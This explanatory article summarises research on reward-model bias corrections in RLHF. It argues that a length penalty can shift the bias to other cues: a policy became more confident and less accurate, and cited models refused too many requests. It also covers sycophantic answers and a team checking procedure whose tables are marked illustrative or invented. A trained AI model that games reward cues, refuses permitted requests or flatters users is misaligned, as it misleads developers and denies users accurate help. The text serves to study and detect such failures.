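With the strongest penalty, the model's accuracy fell by 15 percentage points on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions without answer options. Its stated confidence rose slightly, when it should have fallen too. Training without a penalty did no such damage, so the penalty was the cause. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed this and called the penalty a success.

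Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, where training that can no longer raise the reward through one cue raises it through another. Their explanation is that a length penalty discourages caveats because they add words, and that reward models already tend to favor confident answers. *One Bias After Another* supports the second part with its finding that reward models' accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty.

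The loss of accuracy is better established than the explanation. Confidence rose by only four points, and the researchers did not measure whether the reward model gave confidence more credit in the new answers. The penalty may instead have made the model worse at open questions. The researchers also tested only one small policy, one reward model and one set of prompts, and the four runs at λ = 8 varied enough that the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy was 0.29 to 0.52. Sycophancy showed no clear change.

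Other evidence suggests that the side effect depends on the set-up. Lamparth and colleagues cite Miao and colleagues (2025), who applied a length penalty to three larger models with a different reward model. Quality still declined late in training, apparently because the models refused too many requests. Singhal and colleagues' own penalty stopped the reward from rising on two of their three datasets.

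### Why tests on fixed answers are not enough

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can reliably show whether the correction removed a bias or moved it to another cue, even if the test includes the true quality of every answer.

Suppose a reward model gives one point per standard deviation of length, of confident wording and of real quality. A team removes the point for length, and the test confirms that it has gone. The test result is the same whichever policy the team then trains, since the test answers don't change. But the effect of training depends on the answers that the policy itself tends to write. Without the bonus, training no longer pushes toward long answers, so traits that accompany short answers in that policy's writing become more common. In the simplified case that Lamparth and colleagues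 use for their proof,

change in a trait = −(its correlation with length in the starting policy's answers) / β

With β at 1, four starting policies could turn out as follows. The numbers are illustrative:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
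| −0.5 | +0.2 | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The correction improves the first policy without side effects. The second improves but also becomes more confident, the third becomes more confident and worse, and the fourth only becomes worse. The reward model and its test scores are the same in all four cases. Adding more cues to the test would not help, because the test lacks information about the policy's answers.

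Fixed tests are still useful despite the proof. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which accuracy on a fixed benchmark predicted the quality of the resulting policies fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. A fixed test can screen out bad reward models, though it can't confirm that a particular correction worked.

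By this standard, none of the 30 published works that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported enough to certify success. Five showed quality falling in at least one setting, including *One Bias After Another* and Huang and colleagues' calibration, whose failures appeared only in the new tests. Twelve, including ODIN and RRM, showed that the policy gave better answers but did not track enough other cues. The other thirteen did not isolate or measure the correction's effect on the policy's quality. Many of these methods may work well, since the survey's finding is about what the works reported. The standard is also demanding, since a correction that improves answers while making them slightly more confident would still be worth having.

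Lamparth and colleagues ask anyone who proposes a correction to do four things:

- train or select answers with the corrected reward, and measure their quality;
- track cues that the correction does not target, at least length, confidence and sycophancy;
- report how widely the rewards spread before and after the correction;
- repeat the test with at least two unrelated starting models.

The spread of rewards matters because training depends on reward divided by β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If a correction halves every difference between rewards, the reward model ranks all answers as before, but the policy trains as if β had doubled. It may then write shorter answers merely because it has changed less. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty without correcting for length, WebGPT answers shrank from 230 tokens to 120 and won only 45% of comparisons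 with the ordinary policy's answers.

The list includes sycophancy partly because sycophantic answers can be shorter. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than other answers from the same model. Penalizing length might therefore encourage sycophancy, although it did not clearly do so in their experiment.

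### A checking procedure for a team

Suppose a team wants to correct its reward model's preference for long answers. Before changing anything, it decides to measure length, lists, stated confidence, agreement with users' mistaken opinions, and accuracy on 1,000 open questions with known answers. Multiple-choice questions alone would not have revealed the damage in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment. The team should also include prompts that call for a long answer, where overcorrection is most likely to show.

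The team then trains one policy on the original reward and one on the corrected reward, from the same starting model and for the same number of steps. The original-reward policy is the right comparison because training changes answers even without a correction. The team rescales the corrected rewards so that they vary as much among answers to the same prompt as the original rewards do. In a first trial that takes less compute, the starting model can write 16 answers to each prompt and each reward model can pick the best.

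It also trains a third policy with the correction at half strength. Invented results might look like this:

| | Original reward | Full correction | Half correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average words | 310 | 220 | 265 |
| Answers with lists | 48% | 61% | 50% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 88% | 80% |
| Agreement with mistaken users | 30% | 31% | 30% |
| Correct answers | 71% | 66% | 72% |

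The full correction met its length target but made the policy more confident, less accurate and more likely to use lists. With 1,000 questions, two policies typically differ by about two points by chance alone, so the five-point loss is probably real and the one-point gain may not be. Results also vary between training runs, as the wide interval for TriviaQA showed, so the team should repeat each run several times and try a second starting model before trusting the table.

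The half correction looks like the better choice here. People should still compare a sample of answers from the policy trained with it against the original policy's, because an AI judge may have the same biases as the reward model. They should have time to check facts and not know which policy wrote each answer. If every correction strength had lowered accuracy, length would probably have been a sign of useful content on these prompts. The team could then let the weight on length depend on the prompt, as ALBM does, or re-examine the preference labels.
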